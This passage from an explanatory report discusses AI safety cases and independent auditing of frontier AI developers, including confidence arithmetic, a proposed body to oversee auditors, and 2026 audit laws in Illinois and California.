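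Developers who want to report high confidence have a reason to avoid broad claims. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. If confidence in each part were 95%, and the parts were independent, confidence in the fragment would be about 70%. Ten independent safety cases for ten hazards, each with 95% confidence, would give about 60% confidence that none of their conclusions was wrong. Several separate arguments for the same claim could raise these figures.

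Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify the probabilities, although trying to estimate them could improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts. The panel may not help find unlisted hazards, since models trained on similar material could overlook the same ones. They worked through one cyber example, so the study doesn't show whether teams that write safety cases find more hazards than teams that don't.

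### Who checks the auditors

All of these safeguards depend on who applies them, and auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could also have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would be well represented on its board.

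Financial auditing gives only moderate reason for optimism. Brundage and colleagues concede that conflicts of interest persisted after the reforms, and that auditors who focus on procedure can still miss wider problems. Many people also still believe that an audit rules out fraud, which is another case of false reassurance.

An oversight body could make the scope problem worse if it judged auditors mainly on whether they had completed the prescribed tests. Brundage and colleagues see this danger and suggest keeping the general goals fixed while allowing the methods to change. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess, and they want to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

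The supply of good auditors may be a more immediate limit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduces a nonprofit he co-founded to promote such audits. Its funders include an AI insurance company. He calls the existing standard for AI evaluators an early "bronze standard" and worries that auditors will produce many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

### Laws and pledges in 2026

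Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that yearly audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which could be no more than the price of an AAL-2 audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

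The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer complies with the act, which includes following the developer's own published framework. Because the developer writes that framework, an auditor could find full compliance even if the framework ignored manipulation. The act covers the same narrow set of catastrophes as California's SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws all concentrate on the most severe harms.

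An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists seven things that an audit report must contain. They include the methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, but not the risks that the auditor left out. The text also forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but it lets the developer choose its auditor, so a company could still look for a lenient one.

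California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as a two-tier system. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. Auditors who want a stronger credential can apply to become Independent Verification Organizations. An audit can reduce a company's legal liability, which gives developers a reason to get one voluntarily. This would do harm if a narrow audit protected a company from claims about risks the auditor never examined.

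California has adopted part of the remedy for false reassurance through AB 1405, which requires audit reports to state their scope and objectives. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

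Another California law, SB 1119, covers a risk that the frontier laws leave out. It requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Lawmakers can therefore fill a gap with a separate audit instead of adding to the frontier framework. A separate audit also makes it harder for a company to offset poor protection of children with good results on weapons risks.

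More requirements may follow. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, and a Virginia law requires a study of a similar system.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. On 18 September California's governor issued an order that raises the possibility of placing the state's verification organisations inside frontier companies, Mondaq reports. An embedded evaluator could notice a changed filter or an unlisted system much sooner than a yearly auditor. But evaluators who are there by invitation may hesitate to criticise the host. They would also need permission to choose what they examine, or they could spend all their time on risks the company already tracks.
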